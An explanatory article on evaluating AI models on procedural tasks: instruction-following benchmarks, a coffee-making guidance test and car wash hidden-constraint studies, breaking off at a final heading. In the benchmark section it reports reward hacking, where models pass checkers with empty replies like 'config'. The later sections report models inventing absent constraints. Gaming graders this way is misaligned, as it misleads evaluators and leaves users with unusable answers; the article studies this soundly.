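# Case studies of AI models on everyday procedural tasks, and what their failures show

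## Procedural tasks and two ways of testing models on them

A procedure is an ordered set of actions that someone carries out to reach a stated goal. Examples include recipes, the steps for changing a tyre and the routine for closing a shop at night. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now deal with procedures constantly, in three roles. A model may write a procedure, as when someone asks how to regrout a shower and gets a list of steps. It may guide a person through one, choosing each instruction based on what the person reports or what a camera shows. Or it may follow one itself, as when an automated customer-service agent applies a shop's refund rules and issues the payment.

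The roles make different demands. A written list has to be right before the work begins, because the model can't correct it later if, for example, the grout turns out to be the wrong type. A model guiding someone through the steps can recover from a bad instruction if it detects that something has gone wrong. A model carrying out a procedure itself, such as issuing a refund, fails if the refund is never sent, however fluent its text. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) makes a coarser distinction between procedures that a model only describes, which the paper studies, and procedures whose correctness depends on what happens in execution.

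The best figures on how often people ask for such help come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025, and used a language model to sort the messages into 24 categories. General how-to advice made up 8.5% of them. Users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so that share amounts to somewhat more than 200 million how-to messages daily. The true number of requests for procedures is probably higher, because recipes, tutoring, and health and fitness advice were counted in separate categories. The sample excludes business accounts, so it is a poor guide to how often models follow procedures themselves. In OpenAI's more recent *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, the broader group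 that includes how-to advice, was still among the leading uses of ChatGPT, which by then had more than a billion users.

### Compliant, incomplete and correct answers

Suppose someone asks a model how to descale a kettle with white vinegar in exactly three numbered steps. One possible answer has these steps: half-fill the kettle with vinegar, boil it, and pour it out. That answer is compliant, meaning that it meets the request's explicit demands about the task, the vinegar, and the number and format of the steps. It is also incomplete, meaning that it lacks things the goal requires. Without a soak, much of the scale will remain, and without a rinse, the next cup of tea will taste of vinegar.

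An answer is correct if a person in the stated situation would safely reach the goal by following it. For descaling a kettle, a correct answer might be to half-fill the kettle with equal parts vinegar and water, bring it to the boil, switch it off and leave it for an hour. The person would then pour the liquid away, rinse the kettle well, and boil and discard a kettle of fresh water.

These labels can apply in different combinations. The same good instructions spread over five steps would descale the kettle but break the request. An answer can also include every necessary step and still be wrong, for example by adding a splash of bleach to the vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. Incomplete answers to how-to questions are very often compliant, because people seldom list steps in the request that they don't yet know, such as the soak and the rinse.

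### Tests that a program can mark

At least some kinds of compliance are far easier to measure than correctness. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test built on 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as writing 450 to 500 words, using no commas, or including a keyword a set number of times. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions. The paper relies on programs because human graders are slow and expensive and a language model acting as grader may be wrong, whereas a word counter gives the same result every time. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts. Under a looser rule that ignored stray bold type or a chatty opening line, the figure was 79.3%.

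Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that very small models now scored above 80% on IFEval. They argued that most models had overfitted to its 25 types of instruction, and they wrote 58 new types for a successor, IFBench, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Tülu 3, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

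*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread up to three IFBench constraints over a conversation with four to ten user messages and required the final reply to satisfy them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the fourteen models tested, did this on 48.4% of the tasks, though the fourteen did not include the newest releases of that autumn. The difficulty came from having to satisfy several constraints at once. Forgetting was apparently not the cause, since models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones and longer conversations made no detectable difference.

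Models can still fail these tests, but for how-to instructions, the answers that pass are more troubling. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave models IFBench requests with and without the added constraint. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request well without the constraint, and three grading models gave the answer an average of 9.33 out of 10. When the reply also had to include exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the average fell to 2.00. The checking program passed this reply because it contained five numbers. Among the leading models they compared, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers to the underlying request.

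Training can make this worse, because developers also use such programs to reward a model whenever its answer passes. Yoon and colleagues trained small models this way in five set-ups. The average pass rate on IFBench rose from 27% to 45%, but the average quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. When asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, a trained model replied only "config". A year earlier, Pyatkin and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in a model that answered a pricing problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords without giving a price. They also mention the task of writing a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, which more or less forces the model to choose between following the rule and giving the recipe.

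These cases are extreme and somewhat artificial, and they do not show that models usually answer how-to questions with gibberish. Hardly anyone wants a recipe without repeated words, and Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of their constraints may look contrived. Still, a high pass rate seems to be no evidence that instructions work, because the program gives a good recipe and an empty one the same mark. For the kettle, the program would count the numbered steps and perhaps search for the word "vinegar". It would pass the answer without a rinse and the one with bleach, but fail the correct answer in five steps.

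When a model follows a procedure itself, the program has even less evidence to check. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that following an instruction such as reading each file individually leaves no trace in the final text, which may look the same whether the model opened every file or none. So a tester needs a record of what the model did.

Replacing the program with a language model does not help if the instructions stay the same. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used an automated checker that was told to judge format, not whether the content was correct. With different instructions, a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answers, can assess meaning. Yoon and colleagues told theirs to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity, so an answer can earn plenty of credit for reading well. Chang and colleagues instead had their judge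 compare each answer with a reference procedure and look for any fault that would keep a person from reaching the goal. They took the references from web pages and do not treat them as perfect solutions. When they asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether each one would reasonably achieve its goal, it accepted 96.6%. Their judge agreed with human graders in 80.5% of cases. When Xu and colleagues replaced one judge with another, a model's score moved by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

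### Averages and single cases

Whoever marks the replies, the results are usually averaged over many test items into one aggregate score. Some of these scores are then averaged again across tests. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, explains that Artificial Analysis, an organisation that ranks models, combines IFBench with several other tests into a single index of capability. Because only a program marks the IFBench part, a reply like "No. 0 1 2 3 4," would raise a model's index.

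Aggregate scores are still useful because they compare many models on the same items, and one lucky or unlucky reply barely changes them. But they don't identify where a model went wrong. Young, Gillins and Matthews (2025), in *When Models Can't Follow*, gave twenty short prompts to 256 models and found an overall pass rate of 43.7%. That average doesn't show that 80.1% of the models passed one task while only 2.7% passed another, which required a chain of operations on a piece of text. Scores also go out of date quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now reach the ceiling within months on tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years.

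A case study is a close examination of one task, or a few, with the full record of what the model said and what followed. It can show which step went wrong and what the person at the kettle did next. It cannot show how often that happens. And since it rests on so few trials, a great deal depends on choices that the evaluator has to make and write down:

- the task
- the exact prompt
- the model's version and settings
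- the date
- the number of attempts
- how much help the model gets
- what counts as success
- who judges

Research on the large benchmarks gives an idea of how much these details matter, even those that look clerical. Chatterji and colleagues list a series of models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, that have run under the name ChatGPT, and note that OpenAI also occasionally changes a model's internals and its standing instructions, so "ChatGPT got it wrong" means little without a version and a date. Settings can matter as much as the version. Qwen3.5 27B, another of the models that Xu and colleagues ran, passed 22.3% of the format tasks when it answered straight away and 37.6% when it could reason in text first.

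Young and colleagues set a good example by reporting their test conditions, although their study is a broad survey rather than a case study. They ran all the tests on 14 October 2025, made one attempt per prompt, set the models to vary their replies as little as possible, and allowed ten seconds for each reply. Readers who think ten seconds is unfair to a model that reasons at length can see the limit and give the result less weight.

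Evaluators usually take too little care over the number of attempts they give a model. Xu and colleagues kept a task in their test only if a strong model had solved it at least once in up to eight tries. Yet the best model they tested failed more than half of the format tasks when it had a single try. Evaluators who give a model one attempt should say so, and those who give it eight should report all eight results, not only the best.

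Help includes hints, corrections, photographs, web search, and a second chance after a mistake. The layout of the request can also help. One version of IFBench presents the task and the constraint together, while another provides a finished answer earlier in the conversation and asks the model only to rewrite it to fit the constraint. A small Qwen model trained by Pyatkin and colleagues scored 45.9% on the combined version and 71.7% on the rewriting version. A related model with less prior training dropped from 55.8% to 50.0%, so an evaluator cannot assume in advance whether such a change will raise or lower a score.

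Testers need to define success before they see the model's answer, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever target the model hit. For a question about descaling a kettle, success could mean that the answer has three numbered steps or that following it removes the scale. The judge may be a program, a model, an expert who reads the steps, or a person who carries them out. Having a person carry out the steps is the slowest method and the only one that tests directly whether they are correct, though the result also depends partly on that person's skill.

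Several of these choices also affect elicitation, the prompts, settings and tools that an evaluator uses to bring out the best a model can do. How much elicitation is appropriate depends on the purpose of the test. To find the limit of a model's ability, the evaluator should turn reasoning on, supply the tools and try several wordings. To find out how the model does in everyday use, it makes more sense to type what someone with a question about their kettle would type and leave the settings unchanged.

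## Guiding a person to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

To guide someone through making instant coffee in an unfamiliar flat, a model has to know the steps and also find the kitchen, the coffee and something to boil water in. Phil, who posts as philh on the forum LessWrong, tested this in his own London flat after someone on Reddit remarked that robots still can't go into a new house and make a coffee. He sent the model photographs and did what it told him. He used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it was free and he already had the app on his phone. He told the model at the start that he could follow basic directions such as pushing a button, would ask about anything too advanced, and wouldn't do anything stupid or dangerous.

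The first photograph showed the hallway from just inside the front door, and Claude asked which way the kitchen was. Phil answered that it had to work that out. Claude sent him to the living room, the bathroom and a bedroom before he reached the kitchen, where it looked over the counters and then had him open the cupboards. The first jar it chose held cocoa powder. Claude had asked for a photograph to confirm the jar, and when it saw the mistake, it picked out a jar of Douwe Egberts instant coffee from the same shelves.

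Boiling the water was harder. Claude had repeatedly mentioned a kettle, but when Phil held up the object it seemed to mean, Claude told him it was a saucepan. It asked for another photograph, mistook sun glare for steam, and then decided that the flat might not have a kettle and that the saucepan would do. The flat did have a kettle, on a stretch of counter that none of the photographs showed. When Phil turned the knob on the stove, gas came out but didn't light, and Claude told him to turn it off immediately and find a lighter. Following Claude's instructions, he then lit the back right burner, but the pan was on the front right one. Claude congratulated him and told him to wait for the water to boil, and Phil eventually moved the pan without being told to.

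Claude said the coffee was ready before it had any milk or sugar in it, and offered both as optional extras. Phil, who doesn't like coffee without them, added both without Claude's help, and the result was "a perfectly okay mug of coffee".

### What went wrong

Most of the errors came from adapting the recipe to this particular kitchen. The recipe itself caused very few, since stirring one or two teaspoons of granules into boiling water makes instant coffee in any kitchen.

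Some of the errors were visual. Besides its mistakes with the saucepan and the cocoa, Claude mistook a blue Thermos mug for a black French press. Phil noticed that it made no such mistakes when the object was the focus of the photograph, so it seems to have struggled mainly with small things in cluttered scenes. One reader compared the transcript to being guided by someone with poor eyesight, but was more disappointed that Claude didn't adapt. After several misidentifications, a person who knew they saw badly would have asked for more photographs from more angles.

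Claude also lost track of where things were. Its directions in the hallway didn't fit any single layout of the doors, at least as Phil read them. He took a break of a few days halfway through, and Claude didn't notice that many things around the sink had moved. The burner is the clearest case, because Claude knew what a pan and a flame were but still got their positions relative to each other wrong.

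Phil was most interested in how little Claude explored. It preferred doors it had already seen to looking for others, and once it had a saucepan it gave up on the kettle. It never asked for two or three wide shots of the kitchen. The set-up may explain part of this. Phil walked past the kitchen door between the second and third photographs and could have noticed it without turning his head, whereas Claude had to use a message for every look. Still, agents behave similarly on very different tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, noted that agents struggle when they have to seek out relevant information. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* gives too little exploration as the likely main reason that agents fail at hard block-building puzzles.

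Finally, some of the instructions were incomplete. Lighting this stove requires pressing an ignition button while holding the knob in, but Claude didn't mention the button. Its replacement instructions had Phil turn on the gas before striking the lighter, which is unsafe. Phil also thought Claude should have had him find the milk and sugar before making the coffee. He hadn't mentioned them in his request, but Claude could have asked how he took his coffee.

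### How much the helper helped

Phil recorded the places where he had been generous, and at least two of them probably changed the outcome. The first came while he was still looking for the kitchen, when Claude gave him a confusing instruction to walk straight ahead past a doorway. He took a few steps forward from the hall light and sent a photograph, though he could have asked what the instruction meant. That photograph showed the way into the kitchen. He later named this favour as one of the two things he would most like to change in a rerun, along with the lighter that happened to be in a kitchen drawer. The second favour was moving the pan. If he hadn't, the water would have stayed cold unless Claude had spotted the problem in a later photograph.

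Phil's other help mattered less. He told Claude that there was no kettle in the photographs, which a camera could not have done, but Claude still "found" one in the next picture. He also worked the lighter's awkward safety catch without asking for instructions.

At other points he withheld help. He didn't mention the kettle, and he put the saucepan back where Claude had mistaken it for a kettle. He also rewrote one of his messages. He had told Claude that there were two doors on the right of the hallway, then realised there were four and replaced the hint with a question about which door Claude meant. The published conversation is a second attempt from that point, with less help than the first.

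Phil may also have made Claude look worse by accident. Early on, Claude sent him through a doorway "on your left" where it thought it could see a white appliance, and he ended up in the living room. One reader argued that Claude had meant the left-hand door of two on the right, and that the appliance was the fridge in the kitchen. Phil disagreed because this doesn't fit the words "on your left" or some of Claude's later directions. But if the reader is right, Claude had found the kitchen from its second photograph and Phil walked into the wrong room.

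Whether Claude succeeded depends on whom Phil was standing in for. Claude was a slow but adequate guide for a willing visitor, who would have moved the pan without thinking about it. A robot that did only what it was told would have left the pan cold beside a lit burner. Another reader thought Phil should have given Claude almost no benefit of the doubt. That seems right for the claim about robots, and the run failed by that standard.

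### A time horizon from three mistakes

One commenter tried to quantify the conversation using a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it has a 50% chance of success. This measures the task's difficulty, and the model itself may take much less time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays people to do most of them while being timed. It runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

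The commenter had only one run of one task, and so counted mistakes instead. They found three that they considered unrecoverable without human help:

- failing to navigate between the rooms
- confusing the front and back burners
- mistaking something, perhaps salt, for bottles of milk at the end

They guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, including the milk and sugar. That gives one failure for every 2.3 minutes the person would need.

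Converting this to a time horizon also requires assuming that mistakes come at a constant rate. If the rate is λ per minute, the chance of lasting t minutes without a mistake is e^(−λt), which equals one half when t = ln(2)/λ. Here 1/λ is 2.3 minutes, so the horizon is 0.693 × 2.3, or about 1.6 minutes. By the same formula, Claude would get through all seven minutes without a mistake about one time in twenty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used the same conversion for Tesla's self-driving software, multiplying the average distance between disengagements by ln(2), though it drew on far more than three events.

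The commenter called the estimate "very noisy" and gave a 95% interval of 33 seconds to 8 minutes. The interval is wide because a model that averages anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 mistakes per run could make three in a single run. It still excludes a 20-minute horizon, at which three mistakes in seven minutes would have only a 0.2% probability.

In January 2026, METR (2026) listed the same model's coffee-making horizon as "only ~2 minutes" without an interval, apparently rounding up this estimate. METR used the figure as an example of how much horizons differ between kinds of work. A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by tdko put the model's software horizon at 113 minutes, about 70 times the unrounded coffee estimate. A gap that large is believable, since METR had found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. But the coffee figure is much weaker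 evidence than the others on METR's list, and readers can't tell that without the interval.

The interval also leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it assumes that the constant rate, the count and the seven minutes are correct. The constant rate comes from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), where Ord found that it fitted METR's data reasonably well. He reasoned that a long task may be a chain of smaller ones, and that failing any of them can end the attempt. Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis used a more flexible curve. In that curve, the chance of lasting t minutes is e^(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is lower and rises if k is higher. Estimates of k for AI agents were mostly around 0.6.

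Even that may not describe what happens inside a task. Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling rate, even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. The difference affects the coffee estimate. With three expected mistakes in seven minutes, the even-odds point is about 37 seconds if k is 0.6 (a falling rate) and 3.4 minutes if k is 2 (a rising rate).

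Multiplying chances together in this way also assumes that mistakes are independent and final. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the calculation as only a baseline, and cites an agent using GPT-4 whose code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Claude's mistakes were probably not independent either, since poor vision could account for most of them. But it recovered from its mistake with the cocoa by asking for a photograph before going on. In the same paper's illustrative model, raising the chance of recovery at each step from zero to 25% raises the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to 60%.

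The count of three is even more open to dispute. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if the agent commits to a decision that is wrong on the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from any path to success. Trying the wrong door in an unknown hallway hardly qualifies, and the commenter conceded that a photograph of the "milk" might have let Claude correct the mistake before anyone poured it. Only the burner mistake clearly counts. With one mistake, the horizon is 4.9 minutes. Adding the missing ignition button and the abandoned kettle to the original three makes five mistakes and reduces the horizon to about one minute. The seven minutes are also a guess, and the estimated horizon is proportional to them.

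The evidence shows only that, in this flat, Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at guiding someone to make coffee than at software tasks that take a person the same amount of time.

### Reruns in other kitchens

Several readers tried the task at home. One reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed without real mistakes or major detours, in a flat that was smaller and tidier than Phil's. Phil thought from the screenshots that the model had mostly recognised objects better than he did, although a door reflected in a mirror confused it. The same reader found Anthropic's Opus 4.5 worse and abandoned that run.

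Later comments covered newer models. One reader, guided by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had coffee in six minutes. The only plausible failure was that the model didn't tell them to open the kettle before turning on the tap. It also looked for cups in the wrong place and never checked that the sugar was sugar. The kitchen was next to the front door, so this run didn't include the search that took up so much of Phil's. Another reader tried Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and reported that they "both failed pretty spectacularly". One of them repeatedly told the reader to press a button on an espresso machine that wasn't the power button, then suggested telling the owner that the machine was broken.

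The runs differ too much to show that Google's and OpenAI's models can do this task and Anthropic's can't, though some readers blamed Claude's weaker vision. Only one reader compared models from different companies in the same flat, and that reader never finished the run with Opus 4.5. The readers who tried GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude models had different kitchens, and the setup affects the difficulty. An espresso machine is harder to operate than a kettle, and a model that starts next to the kitchen can't get lost on the way. Gemini 3 Pro's single good run shows that it could do the task in one real home, but is little evidence of how often it would succeed. The reader with the espresso machine thought the newer Claude models saw much better than Sonnet 4.5 had, but still failed at reasoning. If so, better vision alone would not have been enough to make Phil's run succeed.

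### What a controlled version would need

A fair comparison would test every model several times in each of the same few kitchens, with everything put back in its place between runs. Existing tests have done parts of this. Tom's Guide's *Office robot fails a simple task* describes how the company Andon Labs had several models control a robot on the same errand, fetching butter in an office. Anthropic had its model Opus 4.7 use a robot dog to do each of a set of tasks three times, and also had people pilot the robots.

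The helper, like the model, needs rules set in advance. These should cover what to do with an ambiguous instruction, when to step in, and whether a finished coffee includes milk. Ideally, the helper wouldn't know which model was giving the instructions. The tester should record every intervention and whether the model reached fixed checkpoints, such as finding the kitchen or boiling the water. Zhao recommends repeated runs and checkpoints of this kind to measure how failure rates change during a task. To separate poor vision from poor reasoning, the tester could replace the photographs with accurate written descriptions in some runs.

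Above all, a human guide should be tested under the same conditions, with only text and still photographs. A reader who gives technical support for industrial equipment thought a moderately skilled person would beat Claude, but by less than people might expect. This reader had once asked a customer to check that the cables on a unit were properly connected, without listing the three cables, and they took 20 minutes to discover that one was missing. Another reader offered to play either part, but suggested that the guide should perhaps be British, because this reader wouldn't have recognised Douwe Egberts as coffee.

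## Whether to walk or drive to the car wash

The car wash question is much easier to repeat than Phil's coffee test, which nobody can rerun exactly because so much of it depended on his flat and on how he chose to help. The question fits on one line, anyone can put it to any model, and the answer is either "walk" or "drive". On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin wrote that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked, "Should I walk or drive?" Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk.

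Someone who wants to wash their car should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is a hidden constraint, a condition that the request doesn't state but that determines which answer works. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples from everyday advice, such as a nearby pharmacy that can't fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that can't certify a document.

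The post spread quickly. AI sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent after all, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. But four replies from four chatbots are weak evidence about AI models in general, and several people set out to collect more.

### Fifty-three models, ten tries each

Four days after the post, Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service, published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026). Each model got the question with no other instructions and had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a reasoning field. When each model was asked once, 11 of the 53 chose to drive.

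Opper then called every model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and, oddly, the small and older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Another 15 were right between one and eight times, including GPT-5 with seven, and 33 were never right. After the first call alone, more than twice as many models had seemed to pass.

The reasoning fields are at least as informative as the scores. In most wrong answers, the model argued that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving on the first call, but on the bizarre grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. It made the same argument on all ten later calls but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go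 through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

So neither "drive" nor "walk" shows whether a model's reasoning took the car into account.

### Telling the model to state the task

Jo's interview-coaching program, InterviewMate, had answered "drive" when the chatbots answered "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of its instructions was responsible. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 25 February 2026) reports a test in which Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions. In this version of the question, the car wash was 100 metres away.

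With no instructions, the model never gave the right answer, "drive". Telling it to be an expert adviser didn't help. Adding facts about the user raised the score to only 6 out of 20 (30%), even though those facts included that the user was at home and that their Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. STAR, a method borrowed from job interviews, helped most. It had the model write down the situation, task, action and result in that order. With the adviser role and STAR but no added facts, the model was right 17 out of 20 times (85%).

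Jo's explanation is that a language model writes text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. Once the model has written that the task is to get the car to the car wash, "drive" follows easily. The replies fit this account, since all 17 correct ones described the task as mainly about the car, while the three wrong ones described it as about the person.

The gap between 30% and 85% is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the smaller gains could be. Jo credits the added facts with 10 percentage points on top of STAR, and retrieved background information with the last 5, for a perfect score. With 20 trials per condition, the first gain is two more correct replies and the second is one.

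The method was also fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), a follow-up dated 8 March, reports that the same short STAR prompt scored 100 out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo then tested STAR inside InterviewMate's full instructions, which had grown to more than 60 lines. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

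Jo blames the order of the reply. The long prompt told the model to "lead with specifics", and in one manual test the reply opened with the wrong answer, "Short answer: Walk". It then went through the four STAR steps, stated that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

This is plausible, but the long prompt differed from the short one in other ways. It cast the model as a job candidate and asked for most answers in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room to reason. Jo also never tested Sonnet 4.6 on the question without instructions, so the results don't show how much of the 100% came from STAR and how much from the newer model. Jo now thinks that InterviewMate's original "drive" answer, which prompted the investigation, was probably unrelated to STAR.

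In both studies, as in Opper's test, "drive" was always the right answer, so an instruction that made the model recommend driving everywhere would have scored 100%.

### Walking to buy a gift card

Li and colleagues built their work around the problem of telling whether a model answers "drive" because the car must be at the car wash or because the model is biased towards driving. A paired test consists of two nearly identical prompts, one where this hidden constraint applies and one where it doesn't. In the second prompt, for example, the user might be going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The car can then stay at home, and walking 50 metres is the better choice. A model that took the constraint into account in the original question should switch to "walk", whereas a model biased towards driving will answer "drive" again.

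They began with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This let them read the probabilities a model gave to "walk" and "drive" as its next word directly, without collecting replies. They tested 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, each for a trip to the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. Their score was the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "walk" to that of "drive", so a positive score means the model gave "walk" the higher probability.

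For coffee, the score should fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative, favouring driving, at every distance, and the curve would be flat if the need to bring the car alone determined the answer. None of the seven models produced a flat curve. Their car wash curves were lower than their coffee curves but similar in shape, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured driving from 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and from 2 kilometres for the car wash. The car wash apparently made driving more likely, but only as one factor weighed against the short distance.

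The drop between the curves ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 on the logarithmic scale, so mentioning a car wash divided the odds of walking by about 7 to more than 20,000. Six of the models still preferred walking at 100 metres under all six wordings of the question. They did little better on similar trips to a petrol station and a tyre shop, and got only 9 of 108 prompts right across the three scenarios.

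The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash under every wording, which is the correct answer. But it had only a slight preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a modest drop in that preference was enough to make it favour driving. In Opper's test in February, the same model had answered correctly in one of ten calls.

There are two reasons to interpret the curves cautiously. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning in text first. A flat curve is also a strict standard, because a sensible person might choose to drive whether the distance was 50 metres or 10 kilometres, but be surer of that choice at 10 kilometres. When Li and colleagues varied how far someone had to carry a heavy purchase, the curves again had similar shapes, yet four of six models made the right choice at every distance.

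### Five hundred prompts

To find out how widespread the failure was, Li and colleagues wrote a 500-prompt benchmark called HOB. Each scenario combines a tempting feature, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of hidden constraint:

- presence: something has to be at the destination, like the car
- capability: the means can't do the job, such as moving a sofa on foot
- validity: a precondition fails, such as driving on a flat tyre
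- scope: the place doesn't offer the service
- procedure: a step or time window has been missed, such as a shop's closing time

Each of fourteen models answered every prompt ten times. On the 142 basic scenarios where a constraint applied, their accuracy averaged 84.2%, far higher than the car wash question alone would suggest. Accuracy was 61.5% on presence constraints and between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other four kinds. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on presence and 99.4% on capability. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the tempting feature became weaker.

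HOB also has 141 prompts with the constraint removed, and on these average accuracy fell to 73.9%. Models may therefore sometimes choose the cautious option by default. But the rewritten prompts often changed much more than the constraint. They differed from the originals by about ten words on average, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs were close enough for a controlled comparison.

### One hundred validated pairs

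Li and colleagues therefore built a stricter set, CORE-100, in which the two versions of a scenario differ by a small edit. In one pair, the edit replaces "couch" with "lamp", which, unlike a couch, is light enough to carry. Five people judged each version without seeing the other, and could answer "both", "depends" or "neither". Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on each version and the edit reversed their choice, which left 100 of the 141 candidates. They fixed the analysis in advance and finalised each batch of scenarios before showing it to any model.

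In July 2026 ten models answered each version seven times. Let p_A be the share of answers that choose the cautious option, such as driving, when the constraint is active, and let p_R be the share that choose the same option when the constraint has been removed. The difference between them is the model's selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always responds to the constraint has a selectivity of 1. A model that ignores it has a selectivity of 0, even if it always says "drive". Balanced accuracy puts this on a familiar scale by averaging the share of right answers on the two versions:

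(p_A + (1 − p_R)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Ordinary accuracy, as in Opper's and Jo's tests, is just p_A. A model can go wrong in two ways: it misses the constraint at a rate of 1 − p_A, and it applies an absent constraint at a rate of p_R. Subtracting balanced accuracy from ordinary accuracy gives

p_A − (1 + p_A − p_R) / 2 = (p_R − (1 − p_A)) / 2

Ordinary accuracy is therefore higher than balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two error rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, meaning it never missed a constraint but applied an absent one 18% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was 0.91, and its ordinary accuracy was 0.09 higher. GPT-5.4 had a p_A of 0.92 and a p_R of 0.31, meaning it missed a constraint 8% of the time and applied an absent one 31% of the time. Its balanced accuracy was about 0.81, and its ordinary accuracy was 0.111 higher, calculated from the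 unrounded rates.

All ten models invented constraints more often than they missed them, and the gap was statistically significant for each. If a model had shown the opposite pattern, its ordinary accuracy would have understated its balanced accuracy.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Balanced accuracy | Rank by p_A | Rank by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 2= | 1 |
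| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.921 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.913 | 2= | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.908 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.897 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.857 | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.826 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.819 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.805 | 7 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.705 | 10 | 10 |
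| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.933 | – | – |

Opus 4.6 drops from first to fourth and GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth, while DeepSeek R1 climbs from fifth to second. The exact order of the top five is uncertain because the 95% intervals for their selectivity overlap. The human figures also make people look somewhat better than they should, because the same ratings were used to choose which scenarios to keep.

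Balanced accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which isn't always right for practical advice. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel but still gets the card, while someone who walks to the car wash can't get their car washed. A user who only wants instructions that work may reasonably care more about p_A. The paired score is better for testing whether a model responds to the constraint, and so whether its right answers are likely to carry over to new situations.

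Models again did worst on presence constraints. Across the ten models, p_A was 0.73 on the 16 presence scenarios and at least 0.92 on every other kind of scenario. When the user wanted new tyres put on a car and the shop was across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence scenario right, so by July this failure was no longer universal.

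### Prompt fixes under paired tests

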